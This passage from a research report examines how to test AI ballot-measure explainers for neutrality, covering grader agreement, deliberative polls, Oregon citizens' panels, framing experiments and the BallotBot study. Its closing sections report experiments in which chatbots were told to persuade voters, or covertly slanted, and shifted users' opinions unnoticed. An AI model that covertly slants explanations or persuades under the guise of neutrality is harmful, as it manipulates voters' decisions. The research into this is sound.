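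These percentages do not correct for chance. The six models Anthropic tested averaged about 90% for even-handedness. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them. If both graders in Anthropic's check passed about that share, 92% agreement would equal an alpha of only about 0.56. The figure for people is hard to compare without knowing how many pairs they passed.

Anthropic also compared the overall scores that the graders gave each model. On even-handedness, the correlation was above 0.99 between the two Claude graders and 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. On mentioning opposing views, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.76. These are high, but they are based on only six models. Llama 4 scored far below the others on even-handedness, and one outlier like that can raise the correlation a lot even if the graders disagree about the rest.

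The graders also disagreed about pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had noticeably deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. According to the appendix to Anthropic's study, GPT-5 sometimes passed such pairs, while Claude failed them. A grader with GPT-5's standard might pass a school bond briefing that develops the yes case in detail and lists the no case in fragments.

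Neither percentage measures how often the models agreed with people. Consistency between graders is useful because random ratings would be worthless, but two graders can give the same wrong rating.

### Neutral writers, decisive judges

A model that writes neutral answers may not be a neutral judge. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that people disagree about, including 100 debate topics from the website ProCon. When the models could answer yes, no or neutral, they chose neutral on 90% to 99% of the ProCon topics.

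The researchers then had each model write a short argument for each side and asked another copy of the same model to judge them. When the judge compared the two arguments directly, it called a tie only 0.3% to 18% of the time, depending on the model. When it scored each argument separately, it gave both the same score 18% to 32% of the time. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so current ones might behave differently.

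Radharapu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of neutrality. Whether it is one depends partly on how neutrality is defined, because the judges were rating the quality of the arguments and one argument may have been better. The two scores differed by an average of just over one point on a ten-point scale. When the researchers replaced the arguments with one-word answers, GPT-4o called a tie on 98% of ProCon topics in direct comparisons, which suggests it had no strong preference for yes or no without an argument attached.

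Other evidence in the study suggests that the judges have real preferences. For example, they relied on constitutional precedent and took a side on whether children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants should be citizens. A grader might similarly consider a briefing's legal argument stronger than its moral one, and then decide that giving them equal space is unfair to the legal side.

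Asking a grader narrow questions is safer than asking which side's case is more convincing. For example, a tester can ask whether the briefing includes the $18 billion that the state would repay, and have the grader copy the relevant sentence. A person can check that answer in a few seconds. Questions about overall balance leave much more room for a model's own bias to affect its answer.

### Four judges of two encyclopedias

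Model graders can also differ greatly in how strict they are. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four models rate the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries. xAI's Grok model writes Grokipedia. The judges used a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The table shows how often each judge called an article neutral.

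| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

Across both encyclopedias, Claude rated 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles, and their alpha was 0.40, well below the level that Forum AI required of its experts. A company's announcement that 87% of its briefings were neutral would mean little unless it named the grader and gave the definition of neutrality the grader used.

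The judges agreed much more on the comparison. All of them, including Grok, found Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Their ratings were usually within one point of each other, so they mostly disagreed about how much slant should count, not about its direction. Model graders are therefore more useful for telling a developer whether an update made an explainer fairer than for estimating what share of its briefings is fair.

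Vlahos and colleagues argue that Grok's rating of its own encyclopedia shows that the bias is in the articles, not in the judges. The rating is evidence against Grok favouring its own writing. But all four models have probably read a great deal of Wikipedia in training and may have learned to treat its style as the standard for neutral prose. The researchers also took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy. When they repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles without that definition, 86% of the labels stayed the same. This shows that the wording of the instructions mattered little, but it can't rule out a preference learned in training. Nobody has yet compared these ratings with human ones.

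### How graders can share an error

Agreement between two graders is good evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose two graders are each right about 86% of briefings. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 2% of the briefings, and when they agree, their verdict will be wrong less than 3% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they will agree about every briefing but be no more accurate, and their shared verdict will be wrong 14% of the time.

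Model graders may make the same mistakes because developers train them in similar ways and on much of the same text. They also usually get the same instructions and inventory of claims. Suppose 20 of 100 briefings on Proposition 33 use loaded words, and another 10 leave out the existing cap on rent increases. Two graders that catch every loaded word but lack information about the cap will agree on all 100, yet both will miss a third of the faulty briefings.

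Feroz and Kunst had six OpenAI models answer their surveys as simulated readers with the same demographic profiles as the human participants. In the first experiment, all six predicted that milder words would improve conservatives' ratings of the headlines, but the human readers showed no such effect. In the second, three of the models predicted that liberals would react badly to the reframed headlines, but they did not. All six also wrongly predicted a larger effect among people who identified strongly with their political side. A majority vote would not have corrected the errors that all six models shared.

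All six models came from one company, so graders from different companies might share fewer errors. But Free Systems reports that models' ratings of political slant often diverge from those of the American public, and Hall advises against using models in place of readers for now. People can share errors too. For example, two experts trained on the same rules may overlook the same omission.

### Testing the judges

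A tester can find some of these errors by planting faults in briefings and seeing which judges notice. For the school bond, the tester could start with a briefing that both campaigns accept and make several altered copies. One might omit the $18 billion repayment, another the leaking roofs, and others might use each side's loaded terms. Because the tester knows what changed, the check does not depend on another judge's opinion.

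The faults should come in matched pairs, one helping each side. If a model grader flags 18 of 20 omissions that hurt the yes side but only 11 of 20 that hurt the no side, it will make briefings that favour yes look more neutral than they are. Averaging more verdicts from the same grader would not correct this. The same test works for people and could show, for example, whether yes voters notice omissions only when they hurt the yes side.

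The results can then guide how to divide the work among models, experts and voters. Models will probably be good enough to find listed claims in thousands of briefings, with a person checking a sample. Experts are better placed to check legal effects and look for omissions that the inventory also missed. Voters on both sides should judge whether the wording is fair, since they have to trust it. If they object to a sentence that the experts consider accurate and important, the tester should try rewording it before considering removing it.

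## Briefing materials and opinion change in deliberative polls

Readers' ratings show whether people think a briefing is fair. A tester could also ask readers how they plan to vote before and after they read it, but a change wouldn't necessarily mean that the briefing leans to one side, because a neutral briefing may also change opinions. Organisers of deliberative polls take great care to balance the information they hand out, and participants often change their minds anyway.

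### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Ordinary polls mostly record first impressions, and Fishkin wanted to know what the same people would think after studying an issue. Researchers have since run more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* A typical poll has five steps:

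1. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens about the issue.
2. They invite the sample to a weekend event and send those who accept a briefing booklet with the main arguments on each side.
3. At the event, participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and agree on questions to ask.
4. They put these questions to panels of experts and politicians who disagree with one another.
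5. They answer the original survey questions again, in private.

Participants in a deliberative poll, unlike jurors, don't have to agree on a verdict. Some organisers survey a sample of people who don't attend, to check whether opinion was changing anyway.

### Who writes and vets the booklet

Deliberative polls differ in who prepares the briefing materials. *What is deliberative polling?*, a British account from What UK Thinks, describes a panel of experts preparing them. *Deliberative Agenda Setting* (Fishkin, Kousser and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2011 poll on reforming California's government, for which a coalition of civic groups supplied 30 proposals and a large advisory group with a range of views vetted them. The booklet had more than 100 pages, and each proposal had its own page with a summary and a table of arguments for and against.

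Fishkin and colleagues also sketch a stricter procedure for a permanent body that would help choose California's ballot measures. A proposal's supporters might write the case for it and its likely opponents the case against. A committee balanced between the two sides would check both texts for accuracy and balance and have the final say. Each side might also get a right of reply. The same committee would vet the experts. If a proposal had no organised opponents, someone would appoint a few.

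This procedure would let each side keep its own arguments, whereas Oregon's explanatory statement committees have to agree on one text. The rule about appointing opponents would also help with AI explainers, because a web search on an obscure bond measure may find a yes campaign but no opponents.

In the *What's Next California Report*, 23.3% of participants called the booklet completely balanced after the weekend, 59% called it mostly balanced and 17.7% thought it clearly favoured some positions. These are good ratings for a text on taxes and legislative power, but the question did not ask which positions the booklet favoured. The complaint would be much more serious if most of the 17.7% thought it leaned the same way, so a tester who borrows the question should also ask which side the text favours. Some raters also knew the booklet only slightly. About 13% had just glanced at it before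 the discussions began, and by the end 65% had read most or all of it.

### Australia's republic referendum

On November 6, 1999, Australians voted on whether to replace the Queen and the governor-general with a president approved by two-thirds of Parliament. Two weeks earlier, Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues had held a deliberative poll on the question, which they describe in *Deliberation and Referendum Voting*. Of 1,220 people interviewed, 347 came to Canberra for the weekend. Support for the proposal rose from 57% to 73% in the poll, but 55% voted no in the referendum.

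The participants were in effect choosing among three options. First-choice support for a president elected directly by the people, which was not on the ballot, fell from 51.5% to 20.5%, while first-choice support for the referendum model rose from 21% to 64%. First-choice support for keeping the monarchy fell from 27.5% to 15.7%. Many participants seem to have decided that electing a president would bring party politics into a mostly ceremonial job.

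Over the weekend, participants also learned a good deal about the proposal. The share who knew the president's role would resemble the governor-general's rose from 40% to 92%, and the share who thought the Australian flag would have to change fell from 59% to 8%. Correcting the mistake about the flag probably helped the yes side, since some people who liked the flag would have had one less reason to vote no, but leaving it uncorrected would have helped the no side.

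Participants became less accurate on one question. The Labor party was more in favour of a republic than the Liberal party, but the share who knew this fell from 47% to 40%. The panels included supporters and opponents from both parties, which made the parties look equally divided. An AI explainer could mislead voters in the same way by quoting one supporter and one opponent from a party that mostly backs a measure.

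The 57% starting figure needs some caution. Bonham (2023) lists polls from January to July 1999 that described the actual model and put support between 33% and 41%. In the deliberative poll's own first survey, support was 51% among people who did not attend, so differences between attendees and non-attendees can explain only a small part of the gap. The rest may come from question wording or from changes in opinion during the year. The working paper also does not report how far opinion shifted among non-attendees over the same weeks.

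### California's thirty proposals

The California poll brought 412 registered voters to Torrance in June 2011. Support changed significantly on 21 of the 30 proposals. The table shows the share of participants who rated each of six proposals as desirable when they arrived and when they left.

| Proposal | On arrival | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen state legislators' terms | 45% | 81% |
| Reassess commercial and other non-residential property more often | 52% | 72% |
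| Let sponsors amend an initiative after public comment | 59% | 76% |
| Require new programmes costing $25 million or more to say how the state will pay for them | 91% | 90% |
| Let two-thirds of the Legislature amend a passed initiative without its sponsors' consent | 24% | 18% |
| Make the Legislature part-time | 45% | 27% |

The participants turned against a part-time legislature, which had 65% support in a Los Angeles Times poll at the time, so they did not simply come to like reform more.

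Participants' beliefs changed along with their preferences. The share who thought longer terms would make legislators less responsive to their districts fell from 41% to 18%, while the share who thought longer terms would leave more time for legislating rose from 68% to 82%. Both beliefs are predictions, so no tester could mark them right or wrong, but the shifts suggest why people's preferences changed.

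Support for longer terms had already risen from 33% at the first phone interview to 45% on arrival, before any formal discussion. Participants had received the booklet by then, so this 12-point rise is the closest the poll came to measuring the effect of reading a briefing. It is a rough measure because participants may also have talked to friends or read the news, and the second survey was on paper with slightly different wording.

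California Forward, the poll's lead sponsor, later put six of the proposals into Proposition 31, which voters rejected in November 2012 by 60.5% to 39.5%. At the time of the election, Fishkin and colleagues surveyed people who had not taken part in the poll. Average support was 0.61 for the six proposals and 0.53 for the official ballot text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ballot text was complex, but it also covered provisions that the poll's participants had never discussed, including one that environmental groups and unions opposed. The result of a deliberative poll applies only to the version of a measure that its participants studied.

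### Why a shift does not prove bias

Accurate information can change votes. Suppose 50 of 100 voters plan to vote for the school bond and 50 plan to vote against it. Of those against, 30 wrongly believe that the bond would raise tax rates, and 10 of the 30 would switch if they learned that it would not. A briefing that corrects the mistake would raise support from 50 votes to 60. If a tester counted those 10 votes as bias, the developer could improve the explainer's score by removing a true and useful fact.

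A briefing can also be badly slanted and leave total support unchanged. Suppose it corrects the mistake about tax rates but says that the state would repay $30 billion when the real figure is $18 billion. If the correction wins 10 supporters and the false figure drives away 10, the total stays at 50. A briefing that left out both tax rates and repayment might not change any votes either, but it would leave voters' existing mistakes uncorrected.

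So the tester has to interpret the change in votes alongside the change in beliefs. The briefing worked if readers moved towards yes because they learned that tax rates would not rise, but not if they moved because they came to think the bond was free. The tester should ask readers about facts that help each side, because a briefing that corrects only the mistakes that hurt the yes side is slanted even if every correction is accurate.

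### Would better-informed voters vote differently?

Any shift in opinion after reading about a measure would look suspicious if knowing more never changed anyone's vote. Political scientists disagree about how much this knowledge matters. Some, including Arthur Lupia, argue that people can use shortcuts such as endorsements to vote much as they would with full information. Luskin and colleagues think this is too optimistic, particularly for referendums, where voters have no party labels on the ballot and no incumbent's record to judge. They cite research suggesting that many voters in a Los Angeles rent control referendum misunderstood what they were voting on.

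Larry Bartels and others have used statistical simulations to predict how people would vote in elections if they were all well informed. They first estimate how votes differ between well-informed and poorly informed people of the same age, income, education and so on. If 60% of well-informed tenants support a rent measure but only 50% of poorly informed tenants do, the simulation would move the second group to 60%. Several such studies found that significant minorities would vote differently, sometimes enough to change the result.

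Comparing well-informed tenants with other tenants can mislead, because the two groups may differ in ways the researcher has not measured. For example, well-informed tenants may follow politics because they already care about rent control. Deliberative polls partly avoid this problem because organisers give information to the same people whose opinions they measured before.

In Australia, Luskin and colleagues tested whether the people who learned most also moved most. They scored each participant's change as 1 for a switch from no to yes, 0 for no change and −1 for a switch from yes to no, and estimated:

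Change = 0.25 + 0.34 × knowledge − 0.68 × own first vote + 0.07 × group's first vote

Knowledge is the participant's score at the end of the weekend, which the researchers used as a stand-in for learning. The participant's own first vote is coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its coefficient is large and negative mostly because a yes voter can only move towards no. The group's first vote is the share of the participant's small group that first voted yes. The coefficient on knowledge is about two and a half times its standard error, so people who knew more at the end tended to move towards yes.

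This is consistent with information having changed votes but doesn't prove it, because participants who were already moving toward supporting a republic may have paid closer attention. The researchers concluded that a better-informed electorate would have passed the proposal, but that depends on how well one weekend with one set of experts represents being informed.

### Oregon's citizen panels

Most voters will never attend a deliberative poll, but they could read what a panel of people like them concluded. In *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, Gastil (2014) argues that relying on such a panel would be a better shortcut than following a party. Oregon has tried this approach since 2010 through the Citizens' Initiative Review. A panel of about 20 to 24 voters, chosen to resemble the electorate, studies one ballot measure for four or five days. It questions campaigners from both sides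 and sometimes neutral witnesses, then writes a one-page statement with key findings and arguments for and against.

Oregon prints the panel's statement in its voters' pamphlet, and state law (*ORS 250.141*) requires a notice that the opinions are the panel's and not the state's. The Oregon Legislature's *Memo on Rescheduling a Qualified State Ballot Measure* (January 2026) still lists these statements among the pamphlet's contents.

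In *Empowering Voters through Better Information*, Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015) used true-or-false questions to test statements on five measures from 2014. People who had not read a statement got 34% to 50% of the questions right, depending on the measure, and readers got 44% to 65%. After adjusting for differences such as age and education, readers scored about 13 percentage points higher on average, compared with a 9-point gap between people with the least and the most formal education.

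The effect of giving voters a statement is probably somewhat smaller than these gains. The researchers counted people as readers only if they spent a minimum time on the page, and those people may have been better at such questions anyway. In Phoenix, people chose whether to read the statement.

Gastil and colleagues also looked at which facts people learned about Oregon's Measure 92, which would have required labels on genetically modified food. Readers on both sides accepted more true statements and fewer false ones, whether those statements helped or hurt the measure. This is much better evidence about a briefing's balance than a change in votes.

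The statements changed votes in some cases. In Jackson County, 75% of readers supported a measure on genetically modified seeds, compared with 63% of people who had not read the statement. The largest panel majority was the 21–3 vote in 2010 against Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for some repeat offenders. The panel had heard about consequences that even the measure's sponsors had not fully considered. In *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making*, Gastil (2017) reports that reading the statement doubled the number of people at least leaning against the measure. It still passed with 57% of the vote.

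That statement was a sharp critique by panelists who had reached a verdict, so readers may have followed their recommendation as much as their reasons. An AI explainer that copied the statement's style would be giving advice. The list of key findings is more useful to a tester, who could add any missing findings to the inventory of claims.

The Colorado results are less clear. Researchers gave one group the state's official voting guide on a food-labelling measure, a second group the guide and the citizens' statement, and a third group neither. Support was 50% with neither text, 41.4% with the guide alone and 40.8% with both, so the guide was followed by a drop of almost 9 points and the statement added almost nothing. When the researchers counted only people who spent at least 30 seconds on a page as readers, the statement appeared to reduce support and the guide did not. The first comparison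 is more reliable because it keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group.

In Jackson County, the researchers also changed the order of the arguments. When the arguments against the measure came second, 63% of readers rated them weak or very weak, but 61% rated them strong or very strong when they came first. The order did not significantly affect how people said they would vote, so a tester who looked only at votes would have missed its large effect on how convincing the arguments against the measure seemed.

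### What else could have moved the participants

Participants in a deliberative poll get much more than a booklet, and critics have suggested several other reasons why they might change their minds.

Moderators could steer the discussion. In California, only about 2% of participants agreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, but 19% disagreed that the moderator had tried to make sure people considered opposing arguments. A moderator who lets one side's point go unanswered can influence a group without seeming to try.

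A persuasive expert could also sway the result. Luskin and colleagues reply that their eight regional polls on electricity in Texas produced very similar results, even though the experts, booklets and participants differed. This is fairly reassuring about the influence of any one speaker, but less so about that of the organisers, because much the same researchers organised the whole series and could have repeated the same mistake each time.

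Group pressure seems to have mattered less than one might expect. If people had conformed, groups should have moved further in the direction they already leaned, but in Australia only 46% did. The formula above also shows little sign of pressure, since the coefficient for the group's first vote is smaller than its standard error of 0.17. Opinions became less varied in 71% of the groups, but that would happen even without pressure if most people moved to yes.

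Self-selection is a more serious problem. The Australians who came to Canberra were better educated, richer and more interested in politics than those who stayed home. In California, 32% of participants favoured longer terms for legislators at first contact, compared with 25% of a separate sample that the organisers never invited. Fishkin and colleagues reweighted the California participants to correct for such differences, and the results stayed about the same. But people who give up a weekend to discuss politics may also be more willing to change their minds, and weighting cannot correct for that.

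Small panels' results are also subject to chance. In 2014, an Oregon panel voted 11–9 against labelling genetically modified food, while a Colorado panel voted 11–9 in favour. The measures and campaigners differed, but with 20 people the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so either result could easily have gone the other way with different panellists.

Disputes over who controls the booklet are harder to settle with data. *Fishkin* (2011), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, objected that the California participants seemed able to choose only among options the organisers or experts gave them. The lead sponsor's later campaign for Proposition 31 makes this complaint more understandable, though it doesn't show that the booklet was slanted. Once a measure is on the ballot, the options are fixed, but the two sides can still disagree about which arguments belong in the booklet and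 who speaks for the opposition. In Australia, some opponents wanted to keep the Queen and others wanted to elect a president. A booklet with only the monarchists' case against the proposal would have left out the reason many people voted no.

### Comparing an AI briefing with full deliberation

Despite these problems, a deliberative poll could help a tester judge an AI briefing. One possible baseline for neutrality is the opinions people hold after studying an issue, and a poll shows which way people move when they have time to question both sides. The tester can then check whether the briefing moves readers in the same direction.

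A good design would have four groups drawn from the same population: one that receives nothing, one that reads the AI briefing, one that reads the vetted booklet, and one that takes part in the full poll. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a later California poll on 56 policy proposals, used part of this design. It had two control groups, only one of which received the participants' video briefing. Comparing those two groups separates the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion.

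Suppose support for the school bond stays at 50% in the group with no materials, rises to 55% with the booklet and to 62% after full deliberation. If the AI briefing also raises support to 55%, the tester has no new reason to suspect it. If the briefing lowers support to 44%, the tester should find out why. The briefing may have left out the point about tax rates, or the booklet may be at fault for omitting a fact about repayment that the briefing included.

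But matching the direction is a weak test. There are only two directions, so a briefing whose effect had nothing to do with deliberation would still match about half the time. A yes campaign leaflet would also pass if the poll moved opinion toward yes. The tester should therefore also compare what the groups believe. If the poll's participants learn both that tax rates would not rise and that the state would repay $18 billion, while the briefing's readers learn only the first, the briefing has reached a similar result by leaving out the repayment.

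The size of the opinion shift in a deliberative poll is a poor target for an AI explainer. A few minutes of reading usually changes opinions less than a weekend of discussion, and a developer trying to match a 12-point rise might make the briefing more persuasive to get there. The target can also go out of date. If new evidence or a court ruling changes what a measure would do, participants who met in August may have studied a different question from the one voters face in November.

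Cost is the main practical obstacle. In 2011, the California organisers covered each participant's travel and hotel and paid them a fee. If that came to $1,000 a person today, 400 participants would cost $400,000, not counting moderators, experts or staff. At that rate, separate polls on all 14 of California's November 2026 propositions would cost $5.6 million. Holding polls by video avoids the travel costs, and one event can cover several measures, though each then gets less time. The same poll could also be used to test every chatbot, and every update, until the election.

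Related measures are a sensible place to start, since Fishkin and a colleague argued that deliberative polling works especially well when several measures address similar issues. Democracy Community described a 2024 proposal by Fishkin's team and several civic groups for a poll on three competing California tax measures. They were still looking for funders. The billionaire tax and its two rivals on the 2026 ballot would have been a good case for such a poll.

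There seems to be no published deliberative poll on a ballot measure from 2025 or 2026, and no published case of organisers using a language model to write or vet the booklet. So far, AI has helped run the discussions instead. Stanford CDDRL's *California 100 Announces Results of New "California Considers" Deliberative Poll®* describes the online platform used in California Considers as having AI-assisted moderation. The platform prompts small groups to consider arguments from both sides and helps them prepare questions for the experts.

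A model could reasonably write the first draft of a booklet for both campaigns to correct. Like a model-drafted inventory of claims, the draft might leave out the same things as the briefing, so people from each campaign should list their main arguments before they read the draft.

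## Experiments on how explanations change knowledge and votes

Participants in a deliberative poll read a booklet, question experts and argue with strangers, so it is hard to tell how much the booklet alone changed their minds. A randomised experiment can vary only the explanation. Researchers randomly assign voters to read different texts, then compare what the groups know and how they plan to vote.

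Experiments show that ballot wording can change votes, and that chatbots told to argue a side can change them a good deal. There is much less evidence about chatbots that only try to explain, the kind most voters would use.

### Changing the words on the ballot

In the summer of 2010, two political scientists presented 6,101 Americans in a national online panel with two invented ballot measures based on real ones. One would have banned same-sex marriage, as California's Proposition 8 did. Some participants read a description based on an earlier official version of Proposition 8, and others read one based on the 2008 ballot, which described the measure as eliminating same-sex couples' right to marry. The other measure would have ended a ban on public funding for abortions, and it also had two wordings. Some participants also saw endorsements from prominent interest groups.

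The wording affected how people voted even on these two issues, on which many people already have firm views. But endorsements greatly weakened the effect. Voters who know which groups support a measure apparently rely less on its description.

The two descriptions of the marriage ban originally differed on cost too, because the 2008 version predicted that local governments would lose tourism revenue. The researchers removed this difference by telling everyone that there would be no fiscal effect. They accepted that some readers might still think the descriptions referred to different policies, because they wanted to measure that kind of confusion. The result therefore reflects both framing and what readers thought the measure would do.

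Few voters would have cleared up the confusion themselves. In a smaller 2012 survey, the researchers put a prominent link to the measure's full text just below the summary, and only 6% of participants clicked it.

Researchers often describe framing with a simple model in which an opinion is a weighted sum:

Opinion = (value of effect 1 × its weight) + (value of effect 2 × its weight) + …

Suppose a voter rates the school bond's repairs at +4 and its cost at −3. If both effects have a weight of 0.5, the total is +0.5 and the voter leans towards yes. A description that emphasizes the cost might raise its weight to 0.6 and lower the weight of the repairs to 0.4. The total is then −0.2, and the voter leans towards no. The voter's factual beliefs have not changed, so a quiz about the bond would not detect the shift.

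In 2010, a mistake by election officials made it possible to test the effect of ballot wording on real votes. Courts had ordered changes to the ballot language of California's Propositions 22 and 23, but Fresno County printed the old wording while the rest of the state used the new wording. According to *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, the wording affected the result for Proposition 22, which got little attention. It had no statistically significant effect on Proposition 23, which would have overturned the state's global-warming law and had a vigorous campaign.

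This fits the finding about endorsements, though the evidence is weaker. Fresno's voters differ from other Californians in many ways, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers adjusted for those differences. They also compared only two propositions, whose subjects could explain the difference as easily as their campaigns. Still, both results suggest that an AI explainer's framing will matter most for measures that few people have heard of. A tester who used only famous propositions would probably underestimate the effect of framing.

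### BallotBot against the official guide

The most direct experiment on an AI explainer for ballot measures took place in California in October and November 2024. Ash and colleagues recruited 1,463 voters and assigned each of them one of three propositions: 32, which would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour; 33, on rent control; and 36, which increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes. About half got a web page containing the official guide's text on their proposition. The others got BallotBot, which answered questions using passages retrieved from the same text. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024 that is far behind current ones.

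Participants then took a five-question quiz with the guide or chatbot open beside it, and earned $0.20 for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers near the start of the guide, and three were in-depth, with answers in the later analysis or the campaigns' arguments.

People with the guide answered 75.7% of in-depth questions correctly. BallotBot raised this by 13.7 percentage points, cutting the error rate by more than half, and its users answered about seven seconds faster. On basic questions, BallotBot made no difference to accuracy, and its users were more than five seconds slower.

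BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer to an in-depth question. Some of this must be because they gave fewer wrong answers. Overconfidence and errors fell by about the same proportion, so the chatbot may not have made people any better at noticing their own mistakes.

The chatbot seems to have made people more curious. Before the quiz, participants had written down questions they wanted answered before voting. When they later had a chance to look for the answers, BallotBot users spent 80% longer searching but were no more likely to find them. At the end of the survey, about 7% of guide users clicked through to another proposition, and BallotBot raised that share by about 5 points.

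A week later, 1,169 of the participants took a similar quiz without any help. Both groups got about 66% right. The earlier advantage had disappeared, perhaps because it came from looking things up more efficiently. About a third of the messages people sent to BallotBot were quiz questions they had copied and pasted, which could earn them $0.20 but probably didn't help them remember much.

People who had gone back to BallotBot during the week scored 9 points higher on the quiz than other BallotBot users. Those who had gone back to the guide did not score significantly higher, but they gave better reasons for their planned votes, as rated by a language model. Both groups chose to return, so they may already have been more interested in the election.

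### What BallotBot did to votes

After the election, 913 participants reported whether and how they had voted. BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout. The table shows its effect on yes votes, with 95% intervals calculated from Ash and colleagues' standard errors.

| Proposition | Voted yes in the guide group | Change with BallotBot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32, minimum wage | 65.6% | +1.0 points | −10 to +12 |
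| 33, rent control | 53.3% | +8.6 points | −5 to +22 |
| 36, criminal penalties | 52.7% | +9.0 points | −3 to +21 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, and the researchers describe them as imprecise null effects. The estimates are imprecise because each rests on fewer than 300 voters. The interval for Proposition 33 includes both no effect and a shift of 20 points, which would decide most elections.

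All three estimates are also towards yes. Their average, weighted by precision, is a shift of about 5.6 points, with an interval from −1 to +13, so it could still be due to chance. If the shift is real, it would be a lean towards yes rather than towards a party, because the left mostly favoured Propositions 32 and 33, while Proposition 36 was a tough-on-crime measure.

### Why the experiment cannot show that BallotBot is neutral

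Even a precise estimate of zero difference would have shown only that BallotBot and the guide had the same effect on votes. If both pushed readers 5 points towards voting no, the difference would still be zero. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it cannot rule this out.

The quiz can't settle the question either, because some of its correct answers are campaign claims. One question asks how the minimum wage affects smaller businesses and local communities "according to Proposition 32". The correct answer is the supporters' argument that it will benefit local economies by boosting spending and job creation. "It will hurt smaller businesses by raising costs", which is close to what opponents argued, counts as wrong. Another question has the opposite slant, and its correct answer is that the measure would probably reduce local businesses' profits. A chatbot that repeated one side's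 arguments could do well on some of these questions.

Nobody scored BallotBot's answers. In the sample conversation that Ash and colleagues published, a user asks about the controversies over Proposition 32. BallotBot lists two arguments for the measure and three against. It then says that the effect on jobs should be minimal, "but the potential for job losses remains a significant concern." It doesn't give the Legislative Analyst's estimate, that the number of jobs could go up or down by less than a quarter of 1%, until the user asks specifically about job losses. The example shows that a chatbot restricted to the official guide still makes choices about emphasis, though it proves nothing about other users' conversations.

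The participants also differed from typical voters. Over half were Democrats and 17% were Republicans. In the guide group, 53% voted for Proposition 33, compared with 40% of actual voters, and 53% voted for Proposition 36, which passed with roughly 70%. These differences don't bias the comparison between the two groups, but BallotBot might affect a more conservative electorate differently.

### Chatbots told to persuade

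Deliberately one-sided chatbots can move opinion much further. In 2024 and 2025, a team that included David Rand of Cornell University had chatbots argue for one candidate or the other before elections in three countries (Waldron 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

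The same research, published in *Nature* in December 2025, included an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that 500 people took part. The chatbots changed their opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The change was larger than in the American presidential experiment, probably because fewer people had firm views on psychedelics than on Donald Trump.

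A 12-point shift does not necessarily change a person's vote. The scale ran from 0 to 100, as the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* explains, so someone who moves from 85 to 73 still supports the measure. How many votes such a shift would change depends on how many people start near the middle.

The chatbots persuaded mainly by giving a lot of facts, and they became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of the claims were accurate, but Rand noted that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers because it produced more information, faster. With coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI system restricted to human speed and message length.

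This complicates any test of an AI explainer, since facts are what a good explainer is supposed to provide.

Models also differ in how well they persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The researchers had told the models to persuade, so the ranking doesn't show which one would write the most slanted explanation when a voter asks for one.

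Most of these experiments used conversations, while a briefing is a single text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) more than a static message from the same model, which implies a shift of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A tester who measures only the first briefing may therefore underestimate the effect on voters who ask follow-up questions. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained, so measuring opinions straight afterwards will overstate the effect that lasts until election day.

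### Covert slant

Voters who ask for an explanation do not expect an argument for one side. Two experiments have tested chatbots that took a side without telling the user, and their conclusions were quite different.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans chat with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The topics were obscure, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most participants used the chatbot like a search engine. In 81% of first messages, they asked what the topic was, much as someone might ask about an unfamiliar proposition.

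The slanted versions often influenced people, including people from the other party. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more favourable to conservative topics than those who used the neutral one. In a second task, participants divided a city budget among four services and then discussed it with the chatbot. On average, Democrats with the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Participants who recognised that the chatbot was biased were no less affected by it. If that holds for briefings, asking readers whether a text seems slanted can't replace measuring its effect on them.

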